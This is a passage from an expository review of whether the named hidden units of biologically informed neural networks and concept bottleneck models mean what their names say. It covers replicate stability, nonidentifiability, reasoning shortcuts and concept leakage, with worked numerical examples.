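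In P-NET's layer of gene units, AR had a strongly positive differential score. AR encodes the androgen receptor, through which male hormones stimulate prostate tumours, so this result agrees with extensive earlier research. MDM4 also had a positive score, and laboratory experiments by P-NET's developers support its role. TP53 looked important in the original ranking, but its differential score was negative because it scored even higher, relative to the other genes, when the labels were meaningless.

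Every gene unit in P-NET receives three inputs, for mutation, extra copies and lost copies of the gene, so TP53's advantage must come from something other than its number of inputs. Esser-Skala and Fortelny point out that TP53 has many functions and is known to bias other computational analyses. A gene with many functions belongs to many pathways, which gives it more routes to the output. TP53 is also one of the most frequently mutated genes in cancer, so it would help a network fit random labels even if it had only an average number of connections.

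TP53 may still be relevant to metastasis despite its negative score. A gene can be both well connected and important, in which case subtracting the control may remove a real effect along with the bias. The same may be true of ZAP70 in the T cell network.

AR's top ranking is reassuring, but specialists already knew that AR was important. A comparison across cancers is a better test. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET to predict metastasis separately in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, with 717 to 1,668 samples for each. The correlations between importance scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it.

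They conclude that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. This is plausible because the same wiring produced all the uncorrected scores, and a bias towards its hubs would make any two cancers look alike. But noise could also have lowered the correlations, since the difference between two uncertain numbers is more uncertain than either number. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could split the patients with one type of cancer into two halves and calculate differential scores for each half. If the halves correlated at 0.8 while different cancers correlated at 0.2, the correction would have revealed real differences between cancers. If the halves correlated at 0.2 too, the corrected scores would be mostly noise.

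The choice of control could also change the rankings, because perfectly predictive inputs and shuffled labels gave different patterns of bias to subtract. Shuffled labels work better with a fresh shuffle for each replicate, because replicates trained on the same shuffle all learn from the same chance patterns.

### Are replicates now usual practice?

In 2023, Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biology-inspired models other than their own. They found that researchers had trained only one, BIOS, in replicates and had compared only one, DTox, with networks trained on shuffled labels. DTox is also the network whose replicates disagreed badly, so a network that passes one of these checks still needs the other.

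In their 2025 review, Selby and colleagues treat the robustness of the interpretations as an open problem, though they don't repeat this count. One newer design they describe, DeepBINN, gives each pathway its own small network and compares pathway rankings across repeated random starts. They note that its developers claim the resulting list is robust, and they call for more systematic evaluation of the field's pathway-level interpretations.

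Some recent studies of how these networks behave do include replicates. Nordenstorm and colleagues and Lieftinck, for instance, both trained several networks for each condition they compared. Caranzano and colleagues trained BINN several times, each time on a different part of the data, and combined the SHAP scores before comparing true and shuffled pathways. This captures variation from both the choice of patients and the starting weights, but it can't separate the two.

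But people who study the reliability of networks are the most likely to retrain them, so these examples don't show that a biologist looking for a drug target would do the same. No later count seems to have settled the question. The computation required is a poor reason not to retrain a network of P-NET's size, since Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained their replicates on a laptop. It is a more serious obstacle for a network like DCell, which has millions of training examples.

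Rankings can also be unstable in networks that aren't built on biological knowledge. In *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary deep networks, without named hidden units, that detected influenza infection in human lung cells from measurements of proteins, lipids and other small molecules. They ranked the input molecules by SHAP and repeated the training with different random starts. A molecule among the most important in one run could fall below the middle of the ranking in another.

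Claborne and colleagues tested whether the runs were merely exchanging molecules from the same pathway, which might not matter much because a biologist would still find the right process. They converted each run's ranking into the Gene Ontology terms most strongly represented near the top, and the runs tended to disagree about the top ten terms too. Looking at processes instead of single molecules didn't make the interpretation stable, at least in these data.

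The unstable rankings still contained useful information. In the simpler of the two datasets, a random forest that used only the top-ranked 10% of molecules had an average AUC of at least 0.98, compared with 1.0 when it used all the molecules. Different lists can therefore predict infection almost equally well, though on such an easy task a random 10% of the molecules might also do well.

That dataset had only 60 samples, and all the main experiments used one general type of network, so the amount of instability may differ elsewhere. The results also concern measured inputs, so they don't directly estimate instability in the hidden units of an ontology-structured network. But because the meaning of those inputs isn't in doubt, the results make it hard to blame the problem on the ontology alone. Claborne and colleagues recommend scoring several training runs and checking how much each molecule's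 rank varies. This is sensible for named units too, because an average can hide that a unit ranked first in half the runs and last in the rest.

### A stable score can belong to an unstable unit

An importance score doesn't record which inputs a unit responds to, so a unit can keep the same score while its activations change completely.

Suppose the "DNA repair" unit receives input from two genes, each mutated in 100 patients, with no patient in both groups. In one replicate, the unit responds only to the first gene, and another unit responds to the second. In the next replicate, the two units have swapped genes. If the genes have equally large effects, "DNA repair" has the same importance in both replicates, but its activation identifies one group of 100 patients in the first and the other group in the second.

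Testing a unit's stability therefore requires comparing its activations across replicates, ignoring the sign. Lieftinck found that GONNECT's activations changed sign between trainings. For a DrugCell subsystem, a researcher could measure how well its six activations in one replicate predict the six in another. Neither Fortelny and Bock nor Esser-Skala and Fortelny report this comparison. They correlate importance scores, so even the 0.99 correlation after dropout doesn't show that a unit computed the same thing each time.

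Stable activations would be better evidence, but the unit's name could still be wrong. In the kiosk example, the "temperature" unit could partly detect holidays in every replicate. Shuffling the sales figures wouldn't expose this, because the unit really does help to predict sales and so might still have a high differential score. The AR unit in P-NET largely avoids this problem because it receives only measurements of the AR gene, whereas a unit for a broad pathway combines many genes. *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* reports that a network can predict perfectly and still fail to recover the pathway activations that generated its data.

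## Can training on outputs alone fix what a hidden unit means?

Statisticians call a quantity nonidentifiable when different values of it fit the available data equally well. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the competing values would fit the new data equally well too. In an ontology-structured network, the quantity of interest is the activation of a named unit, and the data are usually just inputs and outputs, such as which genes a yeast strain lacks and how fast it grows.

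### Two networks that no strain can tell apart

In the example with four genes, pathway A contains genes 1, 2 and 3, and pathway B contains genes 3 and 4. Each g is 1 if the experimenter has deleted the gene and 0 if not. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the units only add up their inputs. A higher activation means more damage to the pathway, and the output y is the total loss of growth. Here are two networks that both obey the mask:

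| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | g₁ + g₂ + g₃ | g₁ + g₂ + 2g₃ |
| B | g₃ + g₄ | g₄ |
| y | A + B | A + B |

A strain without genes 1 and 3 has the input (1, 0, 1, 0). The first network computes A = 2 and B = 1, and the second computes A = 3 and B = 0. Both predict a loss of 3. But a biologist reading unit B would conclude that the deletions had damaged pathway B if they used the first network, and that the deletions had left it intact if they used the second.

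Substituting the formulas for A and B gives y = g₁ + g₂ + 2g₃ + g₄ in both networks. They therefore give the same output for all 16 possible strains, and would still do so if the inputs were levels of gene activity instead of zeros and ones. An experimenter who only changes genes and records growth can never tell the two networks apart.

Setting B to zero by hand does separate the two networks. With A left at its computed value, the first network's prediction falls from 3 to 2, and the second network's stays at 3. This shows that the networks differ, but not which one is right. To find out, the experimenter could restore pathway B in the real strain, for example by feeding the cells the substance the pathway normally makes, and see whether the loss of growth shrinks. She could also measure the activity of pathway B directly.

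There are infinitely many such networks. For any number t, the formulas

A = g₁ + g₂ + (1 + t)g₃

B = (1 − t)g₃ + g₄

give the same y. The first network has t = 0 and the second has t = 1. At t = 3, B is −2g₃ + g₄, as if deleting gene 3 repaired pathway B.

This is a problem for claims that rest on the wiring alone. *Using interpretable deep learning to model cancer dependencies*, which presents a network called BioVNN, makes the usual argument that because the network encodes the Reactome hierarchy, its hidden layers "can represent actual signaling pathways", whereas those of an ordinary network can't. The word "can" is accurate, since one of the possible values of t in the example may well describe the cell, but the growth data don't reveal which.

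Many training programs add a penalty on large weights, which favours one value of t. If the output weights stay at 1, the sum of the squared weights is smallest at t = 0, where half of gene 3's effect goes through each pathway. Replicate networks would then tend to agree, but their agreement would not show that they are right, because the penalty favours an equal split whatever happens in the cell. If gene 3 acts only through pathway A, every replicate wrongly assigns half of its effect to the other pathway.

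### Scale, sign and order

Some changes to a network alter only the scale or direction of a unit's activations, leaving their pattern and the network's predictions intact. For example, doubling every weight into B and halving the weight out of it doubles B's activations but doesn't change the predictions. This works for units that only add and for ReLU units, which pass on positive sums unchanged and turn negative sums into zero.

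This rescaling doesn't work exactly for tanh, because the curve levels off, but tanh is almost a straight line for small sums. Halving an incoming sum of 0.1 and doubling the outgoing weight changes the unit's contribution by less than 0.001, so a tanh network whose units stay near zero can still be rescaled with little change to its outputs.

Tanh allows an exact reversal of sign, which made Yin and Chen's pathway score unreliable. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, also allows this if the constant in the next layer changes.

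| Change that preserves the predictions | Units that allow it | Does the mask prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping two units | All | Yes, unless both have the same genes and the same parents |
| Multiplying an activation by a positive number | Linear, ReLU | No |
| Reversing an activation's sign | Linear, tanh, sigmoid | No |
| Moving a shared gene's effect to another unit | Linear exactly, curved units approximately at best | No, if both links exist |

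The exception for swaps can arise in practice if, for example, a designer prunes genes so heavily that two pathways are left with the same three genes and the same parent. The wiring then doesn't distinguish the two units, so their names are interchangeable. Neurons within a DCell group can also be swapped, but this matters less because the name belongs to the whole group.

Changing a unit's scale or sign doesn't change the size of its correlation with a pathway, so someone who only wants to know whether the activation tracks the pathway can ignore such changes. They matter when someone sets the unit by hand, because setting B to 1 might mean complete failure of the pathway in one replicate and half of that in another.

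### Curved units, shared genes and deep hierarchies

The example with t is exact because its units only add. With nonlinear units, the output data can contain some information about how gene 3's effect is divided. Suppose A and B are the tanh of the same sums as before. In the first network, deleting gene 3 reduces growth by 1.52 units and deleting gene 4 reduces it by 0.76. Deleting both reduces it by 1.73, less than the 2.28 the two single deletions add up to, because both genes act through B and B levels off. In the second network, where gene 3 bypasses B, the single deletions reduce growth by 0.96 and 0.76, and the double deletion reduces it by exactly their sum. An experimenter who measures the single and double deletions can therefore tell that gene 3 acts partly through B.

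This helps a network like DCell, whose training data include many double deletions. It helps networks trained on patient data much less, because few patients share the same combination of mutations.

Each additional pathway that shares a gene adds another unknown weight. PASNet has 4,359 genes and 28,171 links from genes to pathways. If its units were linear and fed a single output, perfect data would determine only each gene's total effect, leaving 23,812 link weights free. Because PASNet's units are nonlinear, perfect data would leave fewer weights free, but its real dataset is small.

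Adding layers can multiply the routes from a gene to the output. If pathways A and B each feed the same two broader terms, gene 3 has four routes instead of two. In a network that only adds, the gene's effect is the sum over all four routes of the product of the weights along each route. Training can double one weight on a route and halve the next, or strengthen one route and weaken another, without changing that sum. The meanings of the units for the broader terms are then as uncertain as those of the units beneath them, and often more so.

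### A student with the teacher's wiring

A researcher can test for this problem with two networks, a teacher whose weights and activations are known and a student that starts from random weights. The student learns only from inputs and outputs that the teacher generates. The researcher then compares the student's hidden units with the teacher's. This comparison is impossible with a real cell because nobody knows the cell's "weights".

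*The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks*, a preprint from May 2026, applies this test to biologically informed networks. The set-up rules out the usual explanations for a bad result because the data contain no noise and the student has the same model class and exactly the same sparse wiring as the teacher. The preprint reports that a student can still match the teacher's outputs perfectly without recovering the teacher's gene-to-pathway weights or pathway activations. The same failure occurred in classification, regression and survival tasks, and with different biological structures and depths.

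The preprint argues that the problem can only be worse with real data, since a real cell is not a neural network with known wiring. It adds that widely used networks are trained under the same conditions as the student, with no constraints on their weights or pathway activations.

The work is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed, but its central claim is what we would expect from the algebra above. How much the failure matters depends on its form. If a student's "DNA repair" activation were always −2 times the teacher's, it would differ from the teacher's in every sample, but dividing by −2 would recover the original values. A low absolute correlation between the two would be much more damaging, because no rescaling could correct it.

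*ORN*, an earlier paper, describes a network of OR gates (units that switch on if any of their inputs is on) that infers which pathways are disturbed in each cancer patient. In 20 synthetic experiments, an ordinary neural network of similar design reached a comparable reconstruction error but recovered the true pathways with only about 50% accuracy. The ordinary network wasn't given the right wiring in advance, so this is weaker evidence about ontology-structured networks than an experiment where the student copies the teacher's mask.

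Training does sometimes recover the correct weights. In *Artificial neural networks enable genome-scale simulations of intracellular signaling* (2022), Nilsson, Peters and colleagues introduced LEMBAS, the signalling network that Nordenstorm and colleagues later tested with false connections. Nilsson's team first tried it on a system with eight interactions among two external signals, two receptors, two signalling proteins and one transcription factor. They generated data from a version with weights they had chosen, trained a second version on those data, and got the chosen weights back.

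Nilsson and colleagues then constructed an unbranched chain of molecules in which this failed. The trained chain predicted new data perfectly but had the wrong weights. Its internal states still correlated strongly with the true ones, so they suggest that such a network may still predict the effects of interventions. That is reasonable for a chain, where a single signal passes through every unit and each unit's state depends on the one before. In an ontology, two pathways can carry different signals and share genes, so a network with the wrong weights is not guaranteed to predict those effects.

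LEMBAS also had the help of a training penalty that most ontology-structured networks lack. The penalty applied to any weight whose sign disagreed with the recorded effect of the interaction, where activation called for a positive weight and inhibition a negative one. The success in the small system is therefore compatible with the preprint's result.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Researchers working on neurosymbolic models have studied the same problem in more mathematical detail. In these models, a neural network converts an input, such as a photograph, into named concepts, and logical rules written by people derive the answer from those concepts. The training data usually include labels for the answers but not for the concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses how such models can reach high accuracy with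 concepts whose meanings don't match their names, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the subject, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) use a driving example to show that accurate answers on one task don't make a network's concepts safe to use in another. If the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a car whose network mistakes every pedestrian for a red light still stops whenever it should. But if an engineer reuses that network in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on even with pedestrians in the road.

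A smaller example allows an exact count. Each input is a picture of two binary digits, and the answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The rule is correct, and the training data contain all four pictures.

| Picture | Correct answer | Readings that give this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 00 or 11 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 01 or 10 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 01 or 10 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 00 or 11 |

The network can read each of the four pictures in two ways without making an error, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible ways to read all four. Only one is correct, and the other 15 are shortcuts. The total number of ways grows very fast in larger problems. If M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, they contribute a factor of Mᴹ, which is 10 billion for M = 10.

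If the designer makes the network read each digit separately, with the same reader for both, only four consistent readers are possible: one that is always right, one that reverses every digit, one that always reports 0, and one that always reports 1. The last two fail because they report the same value for both digits in every picture. The reader that reverses every digit remains as a shortcut, and no amount of training data can rule it out.

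A mask resembles this second design. Limiting what each unit can receive eliminates many wrong meanings, but not necessarily all of them. The designer of an ontology-structured network, unlike the digit reader's, doesn't supply the correct rule for getting from the concepts to the answer. Training also sets the weights above the pathway units, so wrong concepts can produce right outputs in more ways.

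Training the network to reconstruct its input doesn't necessarily help. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports a task with three binary digits in which the learned concepts satisfied the rule and allowed the network to reconstruct the picture, but were still wrong. If the network merely reverses some of the digits, a decoder can learn to reverse them back, because a reversed digit contains the same information as the original. The same reasoning applies to VEGA and OntoVAE, the autoencoders with masked decoders. Good reconstruction shows that their named numbers retain information about gene activity, but that information may be under the wrong name.

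In their overview, Marconato and Morettin list many benchmarks in which researchers have found these shortcuts, but they concede that it is hard to estimate how common the shortcuts are outside benchmarks. Even when a model could learn a shortcut, it may still happen to learn the right concepts.

Checking the rules for shortcuts in advance is possible for small problems but can be very hard for large ones. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats shortcuts as symmetries of the rules, meaning ways of exchanging concepts without changing any answer. It proves that deciding whether a problem is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. It also gives an example in which shortcuts survive as longer cycles, in which several concepts change places at once. A biologist who checked only whether pairs of pathway units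 could exchange roles might therefore miss a shortcut.

When several meanings fit the data equally well, a model could at least express the uncertainty by giving them all equal probability. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) explains that a common simplification, predicting every concept independently, instead leads a model to settle on one of them with no evidence for preferring it. One existing method approximates the equal probabilities by training a group of models to disagree about the concepts. Ordinary replicates are a weaker check, because nothing in their training pushes them toward different meanings, and a penalty on large weights may lead them all to the same one.

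### What could pin the units down

Under the right conditions, training on outputs alone is enough. Marconato and Morettin's overview includes a theorem from *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025). Suppose no wrong assignment of the concepts reproduces all the right answers, and the model can't become more confident in an answer by splitting probability between concepts that lead to different answers. Then any model that fits the answers as well as possible has also learned the right concepts. The theorem assumes unlimited data without noise, concepts that can be read unambiguously from the input, and a correct rule that gives one answer for each combination of concepts. Real biological data don't fully satisfy any of these assumptions, but the theorem shows that the problem isn't inherent in hidden units.

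The four-gene example shows what different kinds of information would contribute. In the networks that only add, t and the scales of A and B are initially unknown.

| Information added to the output data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| None | t, and the scale and sign of A and B |
| No weight may be negative | t, now between −1 and 1, and the scale of A and B |
| Gene 3 belongs only to pathway A | The scale and sign of A and B |
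| Measurements of B in strains lacking gene 3 or gene 4 | The scale and sign of A |
| Growth with pathway B held in its intact state | The scale and sign of A and B |
| A second output that depends on A and B in different proportions | The scale and sign of A and B |

A gene that belongs to only one pathway can affect the output only through that pathway, so training determines its weight up to the pathway's scale. Having some unique genes isn't enough to settle the weights of shared ones. In the example, genes 1, 2 and 4 are all unique, but the uncertainty about gene 3 remains. A designer could remove every shared gene, but each unit in a network like PathDNN would then represent only a fragment of its pathway, because at least half of PathDNN's genes belong to three or more pathways.

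Sign constraints eliminate absurd solutions, such as the one in which deleting gene 3 repairs pathway B. They don't distinguish the first network from the second, because both have only non-negative weights. They also require knowing whether each gene promotes or restrains a process, which a list of a pathway's genes may not include. LEMBAS can use sign constraints because its database records many interactions as activating or inhibiting.

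The most direct solution is to measure the pathway itself. Measuring it in two strains, one without gene 3 and one without gene 4, would show how much of B's activation comes from each gene. Every other shared gene would need its own measurement, or enough varied samples to separate the genes' effects. A designer can also train the unit to match such measurements, which amounts to giving it labels for its concept.

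Intervening on the pathway also gives the same information about t. If an experimenter holds pathway B in its intact state, any growth lost after deleting gene 3 must have been lost through A, as long as the gene affects growth only through A and B. The experimenter has to act on the pathway by some means other than deleting its genes, because gene deletions are inputs and all the networks give the same outputs for them.

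Additional outputs can help without any access to the pathway. Suppose the experimenter also measures a second trait, z = A + 2B. If the first network is right, deleting gene 3 raises y by 2 and z by 3. Let a and b be the parts of gene 3's effect on y that pass through A and B. Then

a + b = 2 and a + 2b = 3,

so a and b are both 1. In the second network a is 2 and b is 0, which predicts a rise in z of only 2, so the second measurement rules it out. The experimenter doesn't need to know the 2 in the formula for z beforehand, because deleting gene 4, which acts only through B, reveals it.

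A second trait that depended on A and B in the same proportions as growth would add no information. DrugCell predicts responses to hundreds of drugs, but every predicted response depends on the cell's biology through the same few neurons at the top of the hierarchy, so the drugs can't each provide separate information about the pathways below.

Attaching extra outputs directly to the pathway units can make the units more reproducible without making them measure the damage to their own pathways. *Modeling transcriptomic age using knowledge-primed artificial neural networks* describes a network that gives each pathway its own group of neurons and condenses them into one final neuron, which serves as an additional output during training. DrugGene similarly trains every term to predict the final outcome. In the four-gene example, if the deletions occur independently, the best prediction of y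 from pathway B's genes alone is 2g₃ + g₄ plus a constant. The best prediction from pathway A's genes also contains 2g₃. Training each unit to predict y would therefore pull it towards a definite formula, but both formulas would include the whole effect of gene 3.

### Is a rough answer enough for ranking pathways?

Defenders of these networks can reply that biologists don't need exact activations. Biologists mostly use the networks to choose which pathways to study, and a ranking of pathways may still be right even if the weights are wrong. This is a fair point, since Nilsson and colleagues' chain shows that internal states can be nearly right when the weights aren't.

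In the four-gene example, the outputs don't determine which pathway ranks higher. When all four genes are deleted, the growth lost through pathway A is 3 + t, and through pathway B it is 2 − t. A accounts for more of the loss in the first network (3 versus 2) and in the second (4 versus 1). But if t is −1, so that gene 3 acts only through B, then B accounts for more (3 versus 2). All three networks have non-negative weights and make the same predictions.

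The example also suggests how to tell when a ranking is reliable. If effects add up and no deletion helps the cell, a pathway accounts for at least the effect of the genes that belong only to it, and at most the effect of all its genes. That gives a range of 2 to 4 for A and 1 to 3 for B. The ranges overlap, so growth data can't determine which pathway matters more. If gene 3's total effect were 0.5 instead of 2, the ranges would be 2 to 2.5 and 1 to 1.5, and A would rank first in every possible network. A researcher could calculate these ranges from the genes' effects without looking at any hidden units. With many shared genes, most ranges would probably be wide.

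Retraining can't settle the question for larger networks. P-NET's ranking was much more stable than DTox's, but replicates can agree on a wrong split. Esser-Skala and Fortelny also point out that there is no good standard for checking whether an interpretation is accurate.

Nilsson and colleagues' larger simulation is more informative because the truth was known: they generated synthetic data from a reference version of LEMBAS and trained other versions on 400 to 800 samples. The correlation between predictions and the reference was 0.98 for new inputs (96% of variation explained) but 0.8 (64%) for simulated gene knockouts, which disable molecules inside the network. Knockouts also take a network outside the range of its training data, so nonidentifiability may not account for the whole drop. Still, a correlation of 0.8 is much better than guessing, and it is the strongest support here for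 the view that partial recovery is useful.

However, these data came from a network of the same kind as the one trained on them. Nordenstorm and colleagues consider perfect recovery unlikely with current networks because real cells are more complex than the models. LEMBAS, for example, treats each interaction as independent and ignores where in the cell a molecule is, so its weights may have to compensate for processes that the model leaves out. The researchers interpret their test as a sign of biologically meaningful structure in the network as a whole, not as direct evidence about any single connection. A biologist who picks one pathway from the top of a list needs evidence about that pathway, because a good average over the whole network can't show whether it is one of the exceptions.

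## Does training each unit on labels for its concept fix its meaning?

Designers can train a named unit on labels for its concept only if someone has measured that concept, and few cell processes have such measurements. Most of the evidence on this remedy therefore comes from image recognition, where a person can label a photograph in seconds. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the usual design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model first predicts labelled concepts from the input, then computes its output from those predictions alone.

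### From a photograph to concepts to a species

One of Koh and colleagues' two datasets has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with labels for 112 yes-or-no attributes such as "black wing". The first part of the network, g, turns a photograph into one number per attribute. The second part, f, predicts the species using only those 112 numbers.

Training can reduce two errors at once:

L = L_task + λ · L_concept

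L_task measures the error in the predicted species, L_concept is the sum of the errors on the attributes, and λ sets how much L_concept counts toward the total loss. For the birds, Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01. At that value, a change that raises L_concept by 10 still reduces the total loss if it lowers L_task by more than 0.1.

They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent: g learns to predict the attributes from photographs, and f learns to predict the species from the true attribute labels. The two parts meet only when the network is in use.
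- Sequential: g learns first and then stays fixed, while f learns from g's predictions.
- Joint: both parts learn together by reducing L, so the species error can change g as well.

The other dataset has 36,369 knee X-rays labeled for ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. The network predicts arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong attributes | Typical error in X-ray grade |
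|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy somewhat on the birds but not on the X-rays. The attribute predictions were also good, and no one has shown this for most units in a network like DCell. Labels also rule out some failures that output data allow, such as the digit reader that reverses every digit.

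### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose a bird with black wings sits in bright sunlight. The network gives "brown wing" 0.7 and "black wing" 0.2, and predicts the wrong species. A birdwatcher who can't name the species can still see that the wing is black. She sets "black wing" to 1 and "brown wing" to 0, and f then predicts the right species. Koh and colleagues show real cases in which one such correction fixed the prediction.

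On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, accuracy didn't improve much until the program had corrected several groups of attributes, partly because it picked the groups at random. In both experiments the program looked up the true labels, so the simulated expert never made a mistake. A real expert would probably do worse.

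Corrections also show whether f uses a unit as its name suggests. Koh and colleagues trained one X-ray network jointly with λ at only 0.01. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, so f must have relied on something in the units that the true concepts lack. The independently trained network was slightly less accurate than the others before any correction, but it was the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct, because its f had learned from true concepts.

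### Concepts arranged in a hierarchy

Koh and colleagues' concepts form a flat list. In a hierarchy, some concepts imply others, so a network that predicts each one separately can make contradictory predictions. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) gives the example of a medical image in which a network detects a stomach but no abdomen. To prevent this, the network must give each parent concept a probability at least as high as that of each of its children.

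*Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (2020) describes two simple repairs, lowering the child's output to the parent's or raising the parent's to the child's. The method that grew out of this work raises the parent, so each concept's final output is the highest value among the concept itself and all the concepts below it. If the network gives "abdomen" 0.4 and "stomach" 0.7, the final output for "abdomen" is 0.7.

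*GHiML* (2026), a study of sea-floor photographs, explains a problem this creates in training. Suppose the image shows an abdomen but no stomach. The output for "abdomen" now comes from the stomach unit, so an ordinary error would raise that output by raising the stomach unit, even though no stomach is present. The method therefore uses a modified error that, for a concept that is present, takes the maximum only over descendants that are also present. Here that leaves the abdomen unit's own value of 0.4, so training raises the abdomen unit.

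Those networks stop at the concepts. Newer ones use a hierarchy of concepts to predict something else. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, compute a parent's probability from two sets of sub-concepts, those that occur only when the parent is present and those that occur only when it is absent:

p = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the most likely sub-concept in each set. If "contains onions" has probability 0.9, "contains carrots" has 0.3, and the most likely sub-concept of a dish without vegetables has 0.2, then "contains vegetables" has probability ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. A person can correct the prediction at either level, but only the broad concepts have human labels. A program finds the sub-concepts inside a network that has already learned the broad ones, and people then name them by looking at examples.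 *Digging Deeper* (2026) extends the design to more than two levels. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) has separate layers for general and specific concepts, and needs no labels linking specific concepts to general ones.

If a design doesn't enforce the concept hierarchy, researchers can measure how often the network's active concepts follow it. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines consistency as the share of active child concepts whose parent is also active. If "school" is active in 100 images and "building" is active in 80 of those, consistency is 0.8. A network that activated every concept would score 1, so the paper compares networks with the same number of active concepts. Under the strictest limit on that number, the new design's consistency was more than twice its rival's.

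Consistency is useful, but it concerns only how the names relate to each other. A network can label every church as a school and still be consistent, as long as it also labels each one as a building.

### How a correct concept can reveal the class

Suppose the "black wing" unit outputs 0.9 for every crow and 0.7 for every raven. Both species have black wings and both values are above 0.5, so the unit is correct for every bird. The true label is 1 for both species, so it can't be used to distinguish them. But f can separate them perfectly by checking whether the unit's value is above 0.8. Information like this, which helps predict the output but isn't about the concept, is called leakage.

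It also means that an accurate correction can turn a right prediction into a wrong one. Say the birdwatcher looks at a raven, agrees that its wing is black and sets the unit to 1. Since 1 is above 0.8, the prediction switches from raven to crow.

Joint training favors this arrangement because changing it can increase the total error. With the usual logarithmic measure of error, raising a raven's 0.7 to 0.9 would reduce the concept error by about 0.25, which lowers the total by only 0.0025 when λ is 0.01. If f then assigned equal probability to two equally common species, the species error would rise by about 0.69.

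Two groups demonstrated leakage in 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues retrained the X-ray network with only one concept unit at a time. Jointly trained networks predicted the grade with typical errors between 0.44 and 0.50, while predictions from the true value of the same single concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80 across concepts. A unit that carried only its own concept could hardly have predicted the grade so much better than the concept's true value. Independent and sequential training gave errors much closer to those from the true values, and the group suggested that independent training might be the only kind that works as intended.

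In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) then showed that sequential training leaks too. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained two units to detect them. Both concepts were false for every remaining digit, so they should have been useless for deciding whether a digit was odd or even. A predictor that received only the two units' probabilities was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

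Those units were not trained to encode whether a digit is odd. The predicted probability that a digit is a four depends on how far the image is from the boundary between fours and other digits, and that distance varies with the digit's shape. Any unit that outputs a degree of confidence will therefore carry some information about the rest of the image.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent properties were positive, but the network had units for only two of them. A predictor given the true values of those two properties reached an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained network reached 0.999. Each of its two units predicted the missing property with an AUC of about 0.75.

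### Measuring leakage

For several years researchers had no agreed measure of leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two scores based on mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first is concepts-task leakage (CTL):

CTL = (I(unit, class) − I(true concept, class)) / H(class)

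I is the mutual information, and H(class) is the number of bits needed to identify the class. A negative result counts as zero. If crows and ravens are equally common, identifying the species takes one bit. The unit for "black wing" provides that whole bit even though the concept's true label provides none of it, so the CTL is 1, the maximum. The second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts, measuring how much more information two units carry about each other than the true concepts do.

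Parisini and colleagues compared two networks trained on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both had concept and task accuracies of 1.000, and they differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. When all the concepts were replaced with their true values, the first network lost no accuracy, while the second ended up 67 percentage points below a predictor trained on true concepts. The leakage scores distinguished the two networks even though their accuracies before the replacement were identical.

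The CTL's correlation with the accuracy lost under correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight versions of five datasets, and was lowest for photographs of skin lesions. For an older score, discussed in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023), the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

A low score can still mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL values for four designs, each trained once:

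| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| A vector for each concept (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| A probabilistic version (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM looks the purest by far, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. The output doesn't depend on the concept units in the usual way, so training doesn't push them to carry extra information.

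The subtraction in the CTL can also hide leakage. If a unit lacks some of its concept's information about the class but carries an equal amount of class information unrelated to the concept, the score is zero. Estimating the information is another source of error. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it, and tested the measure mainly on synthetic data.

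### Which part of the image does a unit depend on?

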